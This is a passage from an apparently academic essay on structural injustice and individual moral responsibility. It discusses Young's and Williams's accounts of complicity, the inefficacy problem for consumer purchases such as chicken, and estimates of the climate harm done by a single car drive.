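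Young also gives a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused become defensive and point to someone else, and in a structural injustice there is always someone else to point to. She accepts that we should criticise people who take too little action, but Beck doesn't see why such criticism can never amount to blame. He thinks that most people now know about exploitation and climate change and that the larger problem is indifference, so blunter language might work better. Barry and Ferracioli argue that attacks on companies such as Nike helped to draw ordinary shoppers into the anti-sweatshop movement. Both sides rely on impressions. Better evidence would show whether blaming people is useful, but whether they deserve it is a separate question.

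Young would do better to concede the point, because she can still hold the claim she most needs, that taking part in the clothing trade doesn't make a shopper guilty. She would only have to accept that he becomes guilty if he neglects the duty that comes with taking part. In her own comparison, a teacher who takes over a class that can't read isn't to blame for the problem, but she will be to blame if she never tries to teach them. Step 4 of the argument about the town would then become the weaker claim that anyone who drives shares a duty to help change the arrangement and is to blame for persistently neglecting it.

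Barry and Ferracioli think that a concession like this brings Young close to the liability model, which they think would have been adequate anyway. They distinguish being liable to blame from being liable to bear a burden. They also think Young excused shoppers too quickly, because she assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller without them. The law often doesn't require this. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge, both are liable even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Barry and Ferracioli would therefore ask something of anyone who helps to keep unjust economic rules going, could find out about reforms, and could support them without great sacrifice.

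The fires are a poor comparison with shopping, because either fire would have destroyed the house on its own and no single shopper's purchases could keep a factory open. Barry and Ferracioli are more convincing when they say that Young overlooks culprits. In one of Young's examples, a single mother called Sandy can't find a home she can afford within reach of her job, although no landlord or agent does her any notable wrong. Barry and Ferracioli answer that politicians decided how much to spend on social housing and whether investors could leave properties empty. Politicians probably made similar decisions about the town's buses, and a driver who accepts her share of the duty should find out who cut the subsidy.

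### Complicity without guilt

Like Young, who holds people responsible without blaming them, Williams (2018) argues in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* that people can be complicit without being guilty. His main example is climate change. Driving, flying and using the power grid are socially acceptable, and one person's emissions make no discernible difference to climate change. Nobody can avoid all of these activities and remain an active member of a rich society. Williams still thinks that people who live this way are complicit. An accomplice gives a criminal moral support even when the crime would have happened without her, and in his view people give moral support to an unjust society by using its systems.

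Williams builds his case on recent readings of Kant. In one of Kant's examples, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Kant held that one must not lie to him. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro answers that honesty matters because it lets people deal with one another in good faith. The murderer has already destroyed that relationship, so telling him the truth follows the rule but defeats its purpose. Williams extends this to institutions. Doing one's job well normally supports something worthwhile, but an employee who keeps working as before once her organisation has become corrupt supports the corruption.

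Another philosopher, Lucy Allais, describes a case in which someone has no innocent option. In a society that doesn't guarantee everyone the means to live, a well-off woman meets a beggar. If she refuses him, she leaves him in danger. If she gives, he still depends on her goodwill, when he is owed a living that doesn't depend on any private person's goodwill. She can't put this right during the encounter, however generous she is. Williams argues that climate change leaves people in the same position. They can and should cut their emissions and protest, but they go on living by arrangements that will ruin other people's lives.

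Williams doesn't think that guilt, blame, punishment or apology fits this situation, because people had so little opportunity to stay out of it. Pleading innocence doesn't fit either, since people's actions are changing the climate. He thinks people should bring the charge of complicity mainly against themselves. Complicity also comes in degrees, and he is willing to accuse some people, such as those determined to extract the last fossil fuels, much more sharply than others. He admits that his reading of Kant won't persuade a sceptic who objects that nobody can be at fault for what they couldn't avoid. He adds that calling someone blameworthy leaves open who should reproach them and how.

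"Moral support" is the weak point. A friend's encouragement can embolden a robber, but it is unclear whom a climate campaigner encourages by turning on her gas boiler. Williams replies that the campaigner upholds the system by using it, whatever she intends. That seems true of most drivers and flyers, whose habits help make driving and flying normal, but it seems a strange description of someone who spends her life trying to get the gas network replaced. Williams also grants that collective harms have many accomplices and no clear principal wrongdoer, so "complicity" has a looser sense here than in the bank robbery.

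A charge of complicity that nobody can escape often doesn't help people decide whether to use a technology. If the town's driver is complicit when she drives and still complicit after she sells the car, the charge alone gives her no reason to prefer either. Degrees of complicity give her some guidance, since frequent flying for fun supports the system more than heating a home does. Williams also notes that people may be able to opt out of factory farming or sweatshop goods, and in those cases the charge does count against buying.

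The charge of complicity is more useful in politics. Someone who accepts it can't treat a low-carbon household as enough, and she has reason to press people with more power. Schapiro's argument also works in reverse, so that normally wrong acts, such as leaking documents or breaking the law in protest, may become the best way to uphold a decent order. Williams concedes that talk of complicity degenerates into hand-wringing unless people are willing to take part in change. If they are willing, his advice is close to Young's, though he thinks people should feel more troubled while they follow it.

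### The complaint about consumer choice

The American political scientist Michael Maniates made a related complaint in a 2001 essay on what he called the individualisation of responsibility. He objected to blaming environmental damage on individual consumers and expecting them to fix it by planting trees, riding bikes and buying greener products. He argued that people who see the problem this way stop asking who holds power over production and how citizens might act together politically to change that.

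The argument about the town's drivers does this. It starts with a relation of power between groups of residents and concludes that each motorist is at fault. A resident persuaded by it might buy an electric car, which would clean the air a little but wouldn't help the woman who needs a bus.

Maniates claims that private choices won't rebuild a bus network, which is hard to deny, and that attention to private choices crowds out politics. The sweatshop campaign is some evidence against the second claim. Barry and Ferracioli think the campaign succeeded partly because shoppers came to feel that their own purchases sustained the abuse. Many people may never have thought about Philippine factories until someone handed them a leaflet outside a shop. The effect on their politics depends on whether the leaflet asked them to do anything besides shop elsewhere.

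### Users of AI as citizens

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) extends Young's model to AI and combines it with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for finding and discussing common problems. Her evidence on working conditions comes from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of fieldwork. Workers who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, have very short contracts, long hours, constant surveillance and pay at or below subsistence level. Buddeberg finds their situation strikingly similar to that of the garment workers Young wrote about.

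She also sees differences that weaken the case for blaming users. Most people know that someone sewed their shirt, but few users of AI know how much human labour went into it, and Buddeberg says the companies deliberately hide this. People in rich countries could also buy fewer clothes without much hardship, but she considers AI virtually impossible to avoid because it has spread into so many areas of life.

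Buddeberg therefore addresses users as citizens too. She argues that they should help expose the injustices, examine the rules that govern AI, and press for better ones alongside the workers, whose cross-border unions she regards as central. She doesn't make the duty depend on the chance of success, and she admits that the present political climate is discouraging.

Buddeberg's point about avoidance holds for a warehouse worker whose employer sets her pace with AI. It holds less well for someone who opens a chatbot to write a birthday poem, since they could easily avoid using it. Buddeberg groups these cases under "AI systems", and her account would be more precise if she separated them. It also has the difficulty that Nussbaum found in Young. A duty to take part in public discussion is even harder to pin down than a duty to organise, so it is hard to say when someone has neglected it.

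## Does one purchase more or less change how much is produced?

Young thought that a single shopper could not improve a factory by refusing to buy its clothes. Many people think the same about meat, cheap electronics and plane tickets. They reason that each industry is so big that it will make the same amount whether or not they buy, although it would make much less if millions of people stopped. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem, the puzzle of why one person should refrain when many such acts together do harm but no single one seems to matter.

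Whether one purchase changes how much is produced is partly a factual question about shops and their suppliers. Philosophers have mostly argued about it using the example of factory-farmed chicken, because the harm can be counted in birds that live badly. Buying a chicken, like buying one of Bob's dresses, can affect only the next batch.

### A small chance of a large effect

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan all gave roughly the same answer to the problem. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, quotes all three versions to refute them.

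Kagan's version starts with a butcher who doesn't reorder every time he sells a chicken. He waits until he has sold some number, T, and then orders T more. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but every T-th purchase causes an order for T birds. A customer doesn't know where she comes in the sequence, so she has a 1 in T chance of causing the order. Her expected effect is the size of the possible effect multiplied by its probability:

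(1/T) × T = 1 chicken

The order size cancels out, so the expected result is the same whether the butcher orders ten birds at a time or ten thousand. Norcross supposes that Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry responds only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 250,000 birds a year from being raised. That is 25 birds in expectation, the number she used to eat. The expected harm of buying chicken (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up) is therefore as great as if she ordered each bird directly from the farm.

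The argument assumes that a buyer's purchase is equally likely to fall at any point between one order and the next. Budolfson objects that buyers often have evidence against this.

### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost almost nothing to make and Richard doesn't care about waste, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

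One more purchase changes how many shirts Richard prints only if other people buy exactly 18,000, making hers the 18,001st. He then prints 5,000 more. Her expected effect is therefore 5,000 multiplied by the probability that other people buy exactly 18,000. Budolfson calls this essentially zero, without choosing a distribution of sales. The table shows it for four distributions. The first is a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so sales fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in about 95 percent of months.

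| Other people's purchases this month | Chance that they total exactly 18,000 | Expected extra shirts from one purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 15,000 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| The same, but with a 1 percent chance of a freak month in which any total from 0 to 30,000 is equally likely | 1 in 3 million | 0.0017 |
| Any total from 15,001 to 20,000 equally likely | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
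| Bell curve centred on 18,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

On average, Richard prints about 1.3 shirts for each one he sells. The expected effect of a purchase is far below that in the first row and three times that in the last. Kagan's answer of one shirt is right only in the third row, where the buyer has no idea how close sales are to the threshold. So Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't make the threshold argument work.

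In the second row, a 1 percent chance of a freak month makes the expected effect about 27,000 times larger than in the first, though it is still tiny. The first row depends on a curve that makes surprises almost impossible, but real industries do have them. When restaurant sales collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, one American chicken processor was smashing 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

### Do real shops work like Richard?

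Budolfson thinks that real shoppers are usually in something like the first row. Supermarkets and wholesalers reliably have some meat they can't sell to customers, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. He argues that this slack absorbs small changes in sales before they reach a farm, and that even modest slack is enough if it is always there. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows that one candidate has a solid lead. He also says that farmers respond weakly to prices. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to, so even if a purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, it would barely affect herd size.

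In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman reply that a shopper can't tell from slack how close sales are to triggering a change in the next order. A warehouse that restocks only when it is nearly empty just has a large T. A shop that throws away about the same amount whatever it sells will still order one chicken fewer, on average, when it sells one fewer. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, illustrate the point about waste with two imaginary shops. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but an extra sale has the same effect on the next order at both shops.

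The comparison with voting is weak for a similar reason. Voters can read opinion polls, but nobody publishes how close a supermarket is to changing its order. McMullen and Halteman add that an unsold chicken is still in stock when the grocer next decides what to order, whereas a vote doesn't count towards the next election. (Budolfson's story avoids this complication because Richard's leftover shirts don't last into the next month.)

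Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, makes much the same reply about slack and adds that Budolfson's evidence concerns what ranchers do over the next year or so, but lower profits may also discourage newcomers, leave existing ranchers with less to invest and persuade a few to switch to sheep. McMullen and Halteman think the adjustment happens among the producers closest to giving up. Many American poultry growers have heavy debts and short contracts, so a fall in demand can leave one of them without birds for a season. The average large grower raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one delivery by a day, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

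The philosopher Richard Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, points out that Budolfson's argument works only if total consumption is predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons knows that other people are hearing the same reasons, and can't be sure how many will act on them. This is a good reply when a campaign is growing, but a weaker one where habits have not changed for decades.

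Isaacs and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty with a calculation. They start from an estimate by the food economists Norwood and Lusk, which implies that a million extra chicken purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds. If so, those purchases can't all add much less than 0.76 of a bird each, and a shopper usually has no reason to think that hers is unusually ineffective.

Their second argument allows purchases to differ greatly in their effects. Production might rise in sudden jumps as consumption grows, with long flat stretches between them. A shopper doesn't know whether the year's total will fall on a jump or a flat stretch, so her expected effect is an average over all the totals she thinks possible. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that she expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even this confident forecast covers a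 range of tens of millions of birds, and they calculate that one purchase raises expected production by at least 0.68 of a chicken.

Barrett and Raskoff (2023) object in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* that Norwood and Lusk's estimate holds only for large groups of buyers. They report that Norwood himself thinks nobody can in practice determine the expected effect of a single buyer. This objection doesn't count against the second argument, which applies the estimate only to a million purchases at a time.

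Their other objection is more serious. They describe a grocery store that usually sells about 9,750 chickens a month and orders 10,000. It will cut its order by 500 only if sales fall below 9,500. If sales always stay between 9,600 and 9,900, one customer can't change the order. If there is a 1 percent chance of a shock that makes every level of sales equally likely, she has a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing the order by 500, an expected change of 0.01 of a chicken.

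Barrett and Raskoff think that many shops may resemble this store, because they plan around a forecast and change their orders only when it proves badly wrong. The thresholds for changing an order would then always be some distance from the shop's expected sales, however high or low those are. If so, a shopper can be confident that she is far from a threshold even without knowing the national total. Similar planning at each later stage of the supply chain could reduce her effect further.

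Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their calculation assumes there is no link of this kind. Hedden considers the possibility too but thinks it unlikely in an industry with many independent producers.

But shops presumably base their forecasts mostly on past sales, so a customer who gives up chicken for good lowers the figures used for the next forecast. When the store eventually revises its plan, it will expect slightly lower sales. If it never did, it would keep ordering for customers it had lost, and its waste would grow until a competitor could undercut it. The objection is therefore stronger against a single purchase than against a habit that lasts for years.

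Even an expected effect of 0.01 chickens per chicken bought may be enough to make buying one wrong on balance. Hedden notes that this follows if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, which he finds plausible. This reply depends on the harm being very large compared with the benefit, so it wouldn't apply to a product that does each stranger a few cents' worth of damage.

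### How other buyers respond

When one person stops buying, the price may fall a little and other people may buy more. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* shows this with the usual supply and demand curves: a drop in demand leads the market to a new balance at a lower price. How much output falls depends on two elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the amount that producers supply, or that buyers want, when the price changes by 1 percent:

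fall in output ÷ fall in purchases = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

The demand elasticity is given as an absolute value because people buy less when the price rises, which makes the raw number negative. In an online discussion, *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, one contributor cites a figure of 0.68, based on 23 estimates. Suppose that the supply elasticity is 2, so that farms raise 2 percent fewer birds when the price falls by 1 percent. If some buyers give up 1 percent of all the chicken eaten, the price falls by about 0.37 percent before the market balances again. Farms then raise about 0.75 percent fewer birds (2 ÷ 2.68), and the remaining buyers eat the other 0.25 percent. Someone who gives up 25 chickens a year therefore reduces output by nearly 19, provided that her effect matches the average.

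*Excerpt from Doing Good Better*, from a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives Norwood and Lusk's estimates for other foods as 0.91 for eggs, 0.74 for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. McMullen and Halteman expect the ratio for chicken to be close to one in the long run. Farmers who can't cover their costs eventually leave the industry, so the price returns to roughly what it costs to produce a bird and no longer leads other people to eat more.

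If producers can't change the amount they supply, the supply elasticity is zero and so is the effect on output. If you don't buy a ticket for a concert that always sells out, the next person in the queue will. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption, because someone else's similar act would replace yours. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, if a chemist called George turns down a job in weapons research, another chemist will do the same work. The threshold argument doesn't help in George's case, because the problem is that he would be replaced, not that his choice is too small to matter. Venkatesh puts Young's factory owners, whose rivals would undercut them, in the same position.

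Producing less does not always reduce harm. Raising one fewer chicken prevents one miserable life, but a factory that makes fewer shirts may sack some of the people who sew them.

Purchases also have indirect effects through the wider economy. Money spent on a phone bill helps to pay phone company staff, some of whom eat chicken. McMullen and Halteman estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. Even on the least favourable figures they could find, $100 spent on chicken is 28 times more important to the industry than the same money spent on something else. These indirect effects are real, but most are small enough for a buyer to ignore.

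### Technologies that cost a lot to build and little to use

Each chicken costs a farmer about the same, but many technologies have high fixed costs and very low costs per extra user. A town bus burns almost as much diesel with nine passengers as with ten, and another copy of a computer program costs almost nothing to make. If most of the harm comes from building and maintaining the system, one more use may directly add almost no harm. The user's main effect is then on whether the owner expands, replaces or closes the system.

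Budolfson argues that when someone turns off her lights, the change is too small for a power company to measure, so its expected effect on the amount of power produced is essentially zero. This is hard to accept for the amount of fuel burned, because a grid stores very little energy. When households use less, generators have less to supply, whether or not anyone notices. His argument applies better to the number of power stations, since companies decide whether to build one only occasionally, based on forecasts.

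The replies about chicken are weaker for decisions like that. Isaacs and colleagues argue that the poultry market is more like a million independent shops than one giant shop. With so many shops, individual thresholds tend to average out. A rail network or a large online service is more like the giant shop. One organisation makes a few big decisions, often announces them in advance and may publish how many customers it has, so a user may know roughly how far away the next threshold is.

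Suppose an online service adds capacity for 10 million people whenever the number of users passes another multiple of 10 million. Analysts expect 17 million users this year, with a standard deviation of 1 million. By the same calculation as for Richard's shirts, one more user adds about 0.04 users' worth of capacity in expectation. If analysts expect 19.5 million, with the same standard deviation, one more user who uses the service in the same way adds about 3.5 users' worth. On these numbers, joining shortly before a decision to expand has a much larger expected effect than joining long after one, which fits Winner's point that people have the most options early in a technology's life.

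The elasticity formula doesn't transfer well to services with room for every customer, because it describes a market in which producers and buyers adjust to a common price. When a customer leaves a film service, for example, the price need not change and nobody takes her place, but the company doesn't make fewer films that month. It loses nearly all of her fee, since serving her cost it almost nothing. Paying for such a service therefore gives its owner more to invest, per dollar of price, than buying a chicken gives a farmer. A person who uses a free version contributes less money, though she may still count in the user numbers that the company shows to investors.

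Users can also affect one another. McMullen and Halteman say that each person who buys tofu makes shops a little more likely to stock it and producers a little more able to make it cheaply. They also cite research suggesting that people's car-buying choices influence their neighbours'. These effects are likely to be stronger where fixed costs are high, since each new user spreads those costs more thinly, and stronger still for products like messaging apps, which become more useful as more people join. One person's expected effect could then be larger than her own share of the total. Barrett and Raskoff are sceptical about such indirect effects in the case of veganism. They could find no estimate of the effects' size and point out that vegans put some people off.

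## How much harm does one person's pollution do?

Whether a shopper affects a chicken farm depends on how the shops and suppliers in between respond. A driver's exhaust, by contrast, adds carbon dioxide directly to the air, and it hardly matters when she burns the petrol. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, a study of climate treaties, treats warming as depending on the total that people have emitted, regardless of how those emissions were spread over time.

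If the driver stays at home, petrol gets very slightly cheaper and other people burn some of what she would have used, just as other people eat some of the chicken that one person gives up. The figures below measure the effect of her exhaust, which is somewhat larger than the effect she would prevent by staying at home. People dispute whether such a small addition harms anyone.

### A Sunday drive

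The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that a single drive does no harm. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005) he asks whether anyone has a moral obligation not to drive a petrol-hungry SUV on a Sunday just for fun. He considers several principles that might support such an obligation, including the duty not to harm others, and concludes that none of them does.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that his Sunday drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which would happen without it and would not happen because of it alone. He grants that an act can sometimes cause harm without being necessary or sufficient. If three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in still causes the death. But he thinks we pick her out as a cause only because her act is unusual and she intends the harm, and neither is true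 of a Sunday driver. No storm or drought can be traced to the drive, which he compares to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood anyway.

The test of intention and unusualness gives odd results for pollution. Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, imagine a man called Arthur who hates humanity and runs a big petrol engine in his backyard for an hour every Sunday to damage the environment. His act is intentional and unusual, but it would be absurd to say that Arthur causes climate change while a joyrider with the same emissions doesn't.

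Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks that people have an obligation to get their governments to act on climate change, and that it may be morally better not to waste petrol. He would rather someone enjoyed the drive while campaigning to make it illegal than stayed at home and did nothing else. It is hard to defend this obligation while excusing the drive because, as Julia Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, one signature on a petition is no more likely to decide the outcome than one drive is. If a drive isn't wrong because its effect is too small, the same reasoning may mean that nobody has a duty to write to a politician.

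### Oil, hair and millionths of a second

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defend the same position at greater length. One of their arguments is that dangerous climate change is an emergent phenomenon, meaning that the whole has a property that its parts lack. Just as a single molecule of oil isn't slimy, a single molecule of greenhouse gas doesn't cause a small part of a flood. In a passage quoted in Vance's *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, they compare a joyride to a plucked hair, which makes no difference to whether someone is bald. Vance writes that a gallon's worth of exhaust is to the carbon dioxide in the air as one drop from an eye-dropper is to a flood a metre deep that covers forty Vatican Cities.

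In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), Chappell replies to the argument about emergence that adding a molecule to an amount that is already large can make things worse, even though a molecule does no harm by itself. Ice is also emergent. It takes at least 275 water molecules to form its crystal structure, so the 275th makes a difference although it isn't icy. Baldness is a misleading comparison because "bald" is a vague word. Whether a river overflows its bank doesn't depend on how we use a word, so there must be a smallest amount of extra rain that will make it overflow. If chance plays a part, each addition raises the probability a little.

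The claim that one person's pollution harms nobody is easier to defend when the harm is gradual, because the point at which it makes a life worse is vague. Nefsky thinks that if one drive raises the sea by a trillionth of a metre, it may make nobody's life worse, even though a rise of a metre would ruin many lives. But people also die in heatwaves, and the line between dying and surviving is not vague.

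Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue from timing, as Budolfson does. They argue that if a drive did push the climate over some threshold, other people's emissions would have done so a fraction of a second later, and that so short a delay has no moral significance. By an older figure, the world emits roughly 28 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 900 tonnes a second. At that rate, it takes 22 millionths of a second to emit the 20 kilograms that a car might emit in 100 kilometres.

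But that delay applies to the whole process of warming. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group that estimates climate damage, projects that by 2100 a high-emissions path will add 73 deaths a year for every 100,000 people, or about seven million a year in a world of ten billion. Delaying the process by a year would therefore mean about seven million fewer deaths by the end of the century. A year contains about 1.4 trillion intervals of 22 millionths of a second, so each delay of that length prevents, on average, about one two-hundred-thousandth of a death. This estimate is rough, partly because the world would probably be emitting faster by then, which would make the delay shorter. But if the true figure were zero, it would be hard to explain how 1.4 trillion such delays could together prevent millions of deaths.

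### Expected harm

Avram Hiller argues against the Sunday drive in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* He agrees that one person's share of the world's emissions is minute, but thinks it still matters because the total harm is so large. He starts from the philosopher John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one to two people, mostly in the developing world. Hiller calculates that each kilogram then causes an expected 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. A 25-mile drive in his gas-guzzler emits 14.1 kilograms, which comes to about six hours, so by his calculation the drive is as bad as ruining a stranger's afternoon.

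Some people doubt that 100,000 ruined afternoons are as bad as one ruined life. Hiller offers them another version, in which the driver takes a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining someone's life. He imagines a machine that picks a random number whenever anyone goes for a drive, and ruins a life if the number matches one set in advance.

Hiller's figure is the average harm per kilogram, which he gets by dividing total harm by total emissions. But the driver needs to know how much harm the next kilogram adds. If damage accelerates as the planet warms, the next kilogram does more harm than the average, and if catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, it may do less. Hiller accepts that the next kilogram's harm can differ from the average, and uses the average because nobody knows where the thresholds are.

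John Broome reaches a similar conclusion by another route in his 2019 paper "Against Denialism", which Bakshi (2023) reconstructs and criticises in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*. Broome argues that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance today can lead to entirely different weather in a few decades. Because of one Sunday drive, typhoons will form at other times and places, and cholera will reach different people. Some who would have died will live, and others will die instead. He concludes that the drive is certain to do harm, good or both. To show that it does more harm than good in expectation, he relies on the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage done by emitting one more tonne.

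The chaos adds less to this argument than it seems to. Nefsky objects that a random disturbance is as likely to prevent a typhoon as to cause one, so these effects cancel out in expectation. She argues that a drive has no other effect unless it pushes the world's peak emissions over a threshold, which she thinks is very unlikely. But people will have to stop adding carbon dioxide at some point, and the drive raises the final total by 20 kilograms unless a strict cap forces someone else to emit less. Those 20 kilograms will probably cross no threshold, but as with the butcher's orders, a low chance of crossing one doesn't by itself lower the expected harm.

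Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also require people to skip a breath whenever they comfortably can, because breathing puts carbon dioxide into the air. Climate scientists usually reply that breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took out of the air. Bakshi says Broome can't use this reply, since Broome counts only expected harm. But this cycle is why the expected harm of breathing is close to zero, since the carbon in a loaf of bread soon returns to the air whoever eats it.

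Bakshi also argues that staying at home disturbs the weather, so Broome must condemn both driving and not driving. This doesn't follow, because on the rule that Bakshi attributes to Broome, an act is wrong only if some alternative has a better expected outcome. Driving and staying at home both change which typhoons occur, but driving also burns petrol, so its expected outcome is worse.

### How much harm a tonne does

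R. Daniel Bressler, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, estimated in 2021 how many people each extra tonne of carbon dioxide kills. Columbia Climate School's *More Carbon Emissions Will Kill More People* describes his method. He took the central estimates from several public-health studies of how temperature affects death rates and added them to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. On a path that leads to 4.1°C of warming by 2100, each tonne added to emissions in 2020 would cause 0.000226 deaths this century, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. An average American's lifetime emissions, which Bressler puts at 1,276 tonnes, would cause 0.29 deaths. He counts only deaths directly related to temperature, such as those from heat stroke, and leaves out deaths from floods, crop failures, infectious diseases and wars.

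In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) very tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world's response to climate change is very weak, and by about half a year if it is moderately strong. The higher figure is consistent with Bressler's estimate if each death shortens a life by about 22 years.

The Climate Impact Lab combined records of 399 million deaths in 41 countries with local temperatures, and estimated how much people protect themselves as they grow richer and get used to heat. It then used 33 climate simulations to project death rates for more than 24,000 regions. It puts the cost of one more tonne of carbon dioxide, counting both deaths and adaptation, at $36.6 if emissions stay high and $17.1 if they are moderate. But the uncertainty is large. If emissions stay high, the middle half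 of the estimates runs from minus $7.8 to $73, where a negative figure means that the extra tonne does more good than harm.

Warming causes deaths from heat but also prevents deaths from cold. The Climate Impact Lab expects that by 2100, on a high-emissions path, warming will save about 230 lives a year per 100,000 people in Oslo and cause about 160 deaths a year per 100,000 in Accra. An average offsets these deaths with the lives saved, but fewer winter deaths in Oslo don't help people in Accra. A net figure therefore understates what emitters do to the people they harm.

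Marshall Burke and colleagues published much higher figures in *Nature* in March 2026. They estimated how warming affects economic output and used climate models to trace the warming to particular emissions. In one of their examples, a person took one extra long-haul flight a year for a decade. According to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), those flights did about $165 of damage by 2020 and will do about $25,000 more between 2021 and 2100, or roughly $2,500 a flight. Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* reports their social cost of carbon as about $1,013 a tonne. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, gives $66 a tonne in its baseline.

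Most of that gap probably comes from how long the damage from a hot year lasts. If a hot year lowers a country's output by 1 percent for thirty years, the loss is about thirty times as large as if output recovers after one year. Burke and colleagues found that the effects can last a long time, and including the delayed effects nearly quintupled their estimate of the damage from the oil company Saudi Aramco's emissions. Their result therefore depends heavily on how well past data can show slow effects on growth. David Castells-Quintana, an economist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Historical carbon emissions will generate greater economic costs in the future* (2026), said that the figures should be read as estimates, not definitive values.

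The researchers also count different things. Nolt includes severe suffering as well as death, which helps explain why his figure is several times Bressler's. Burke and colleagues measure mostly lost output, so they leave out the loss of species and homelands. *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) points out that current estimates of the social cost of carbon also leave out the deaths that climate change causes by worsening air pollution.

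Dollar estimates also depend on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2 percent a year, $100 of damage in 2100 counts as about $23 today, and at 3 percent as about $11. The Climate Impact Lab's estimate falls from $36.6 to $22.1 with the discount rate and the valuation of deaths that the US government used under President Obama. A tonne does more harm in a hotter world, so every estimate depends on a guess about what other people will emit.

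### A drive of 100 kilometres

A car that does about 28 miles per gallon emits roughly 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide over 100 kilometres (62 miles). That is one fiftieth of a tonne, so the drive does one fiftieth of the harm of a tonne. To get a figure per tonne from Broome's estimate, the table divides the years of life by Bressler's 1,276 tonnes.

| Estimate | Harm per tonne | Harm from the drive |
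|---|---|---|
| Hiller, from Nolt | 430 person-hours of serious harm | 8.6 person-hours, or a 1 in 70,000 risk of ruining a life |
| Broome | 3.4 to 48 hours of life | 4 to 58 minutes of life |
| Bressler, deaths | 0.000226 deaths | 0.0000045 deaths, or 1 in 220,000 |
| Climate Impact Lab, deaths and adaptation only | $17.1 to $36.6 | 34 to 73 cents |
| DICE, 2023 version | $66 | $1.32 |
| Bressler, DICE with deaths added | $258 | $5.16 |
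| Burke and colleagues | $1,013 | $20 |

The highest figure for total damage is about fifteen times the lowest, but none of the central estimates is zero. Most of them leave out harms that are hard to count.

### What a risk of 1 in 220,000 shows

These numbers are a good reason to reject the claim that the drive is harmless, but they don't show that it is wrong on balance, because that also depends on what the driver gains. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if every non-zero harm made an act wrong, people would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik reply that this confuses a pro tanto wrong, which other reasons can outweigh, with a wrong on balance. Pinching someone's finger for no reason is wrong even though it hurts for only a second. Cooking dinner does a little harm too, but people need to eat. Skjerve and Lavik think a joyride is more like the pinch,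 since a walk or a trip in an electric car would also be fun.

How much a small chance matters also depends on the stakes, and it can matter a great deal when a life is at risk. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks compares two searches of a shopping mall, one for a lost teddy bear and one for a lost child. After an hour without success, the chance of finding either is equally low. People can reasonably stop looking for the bear, but it would be outrageous to stop looking for the child.

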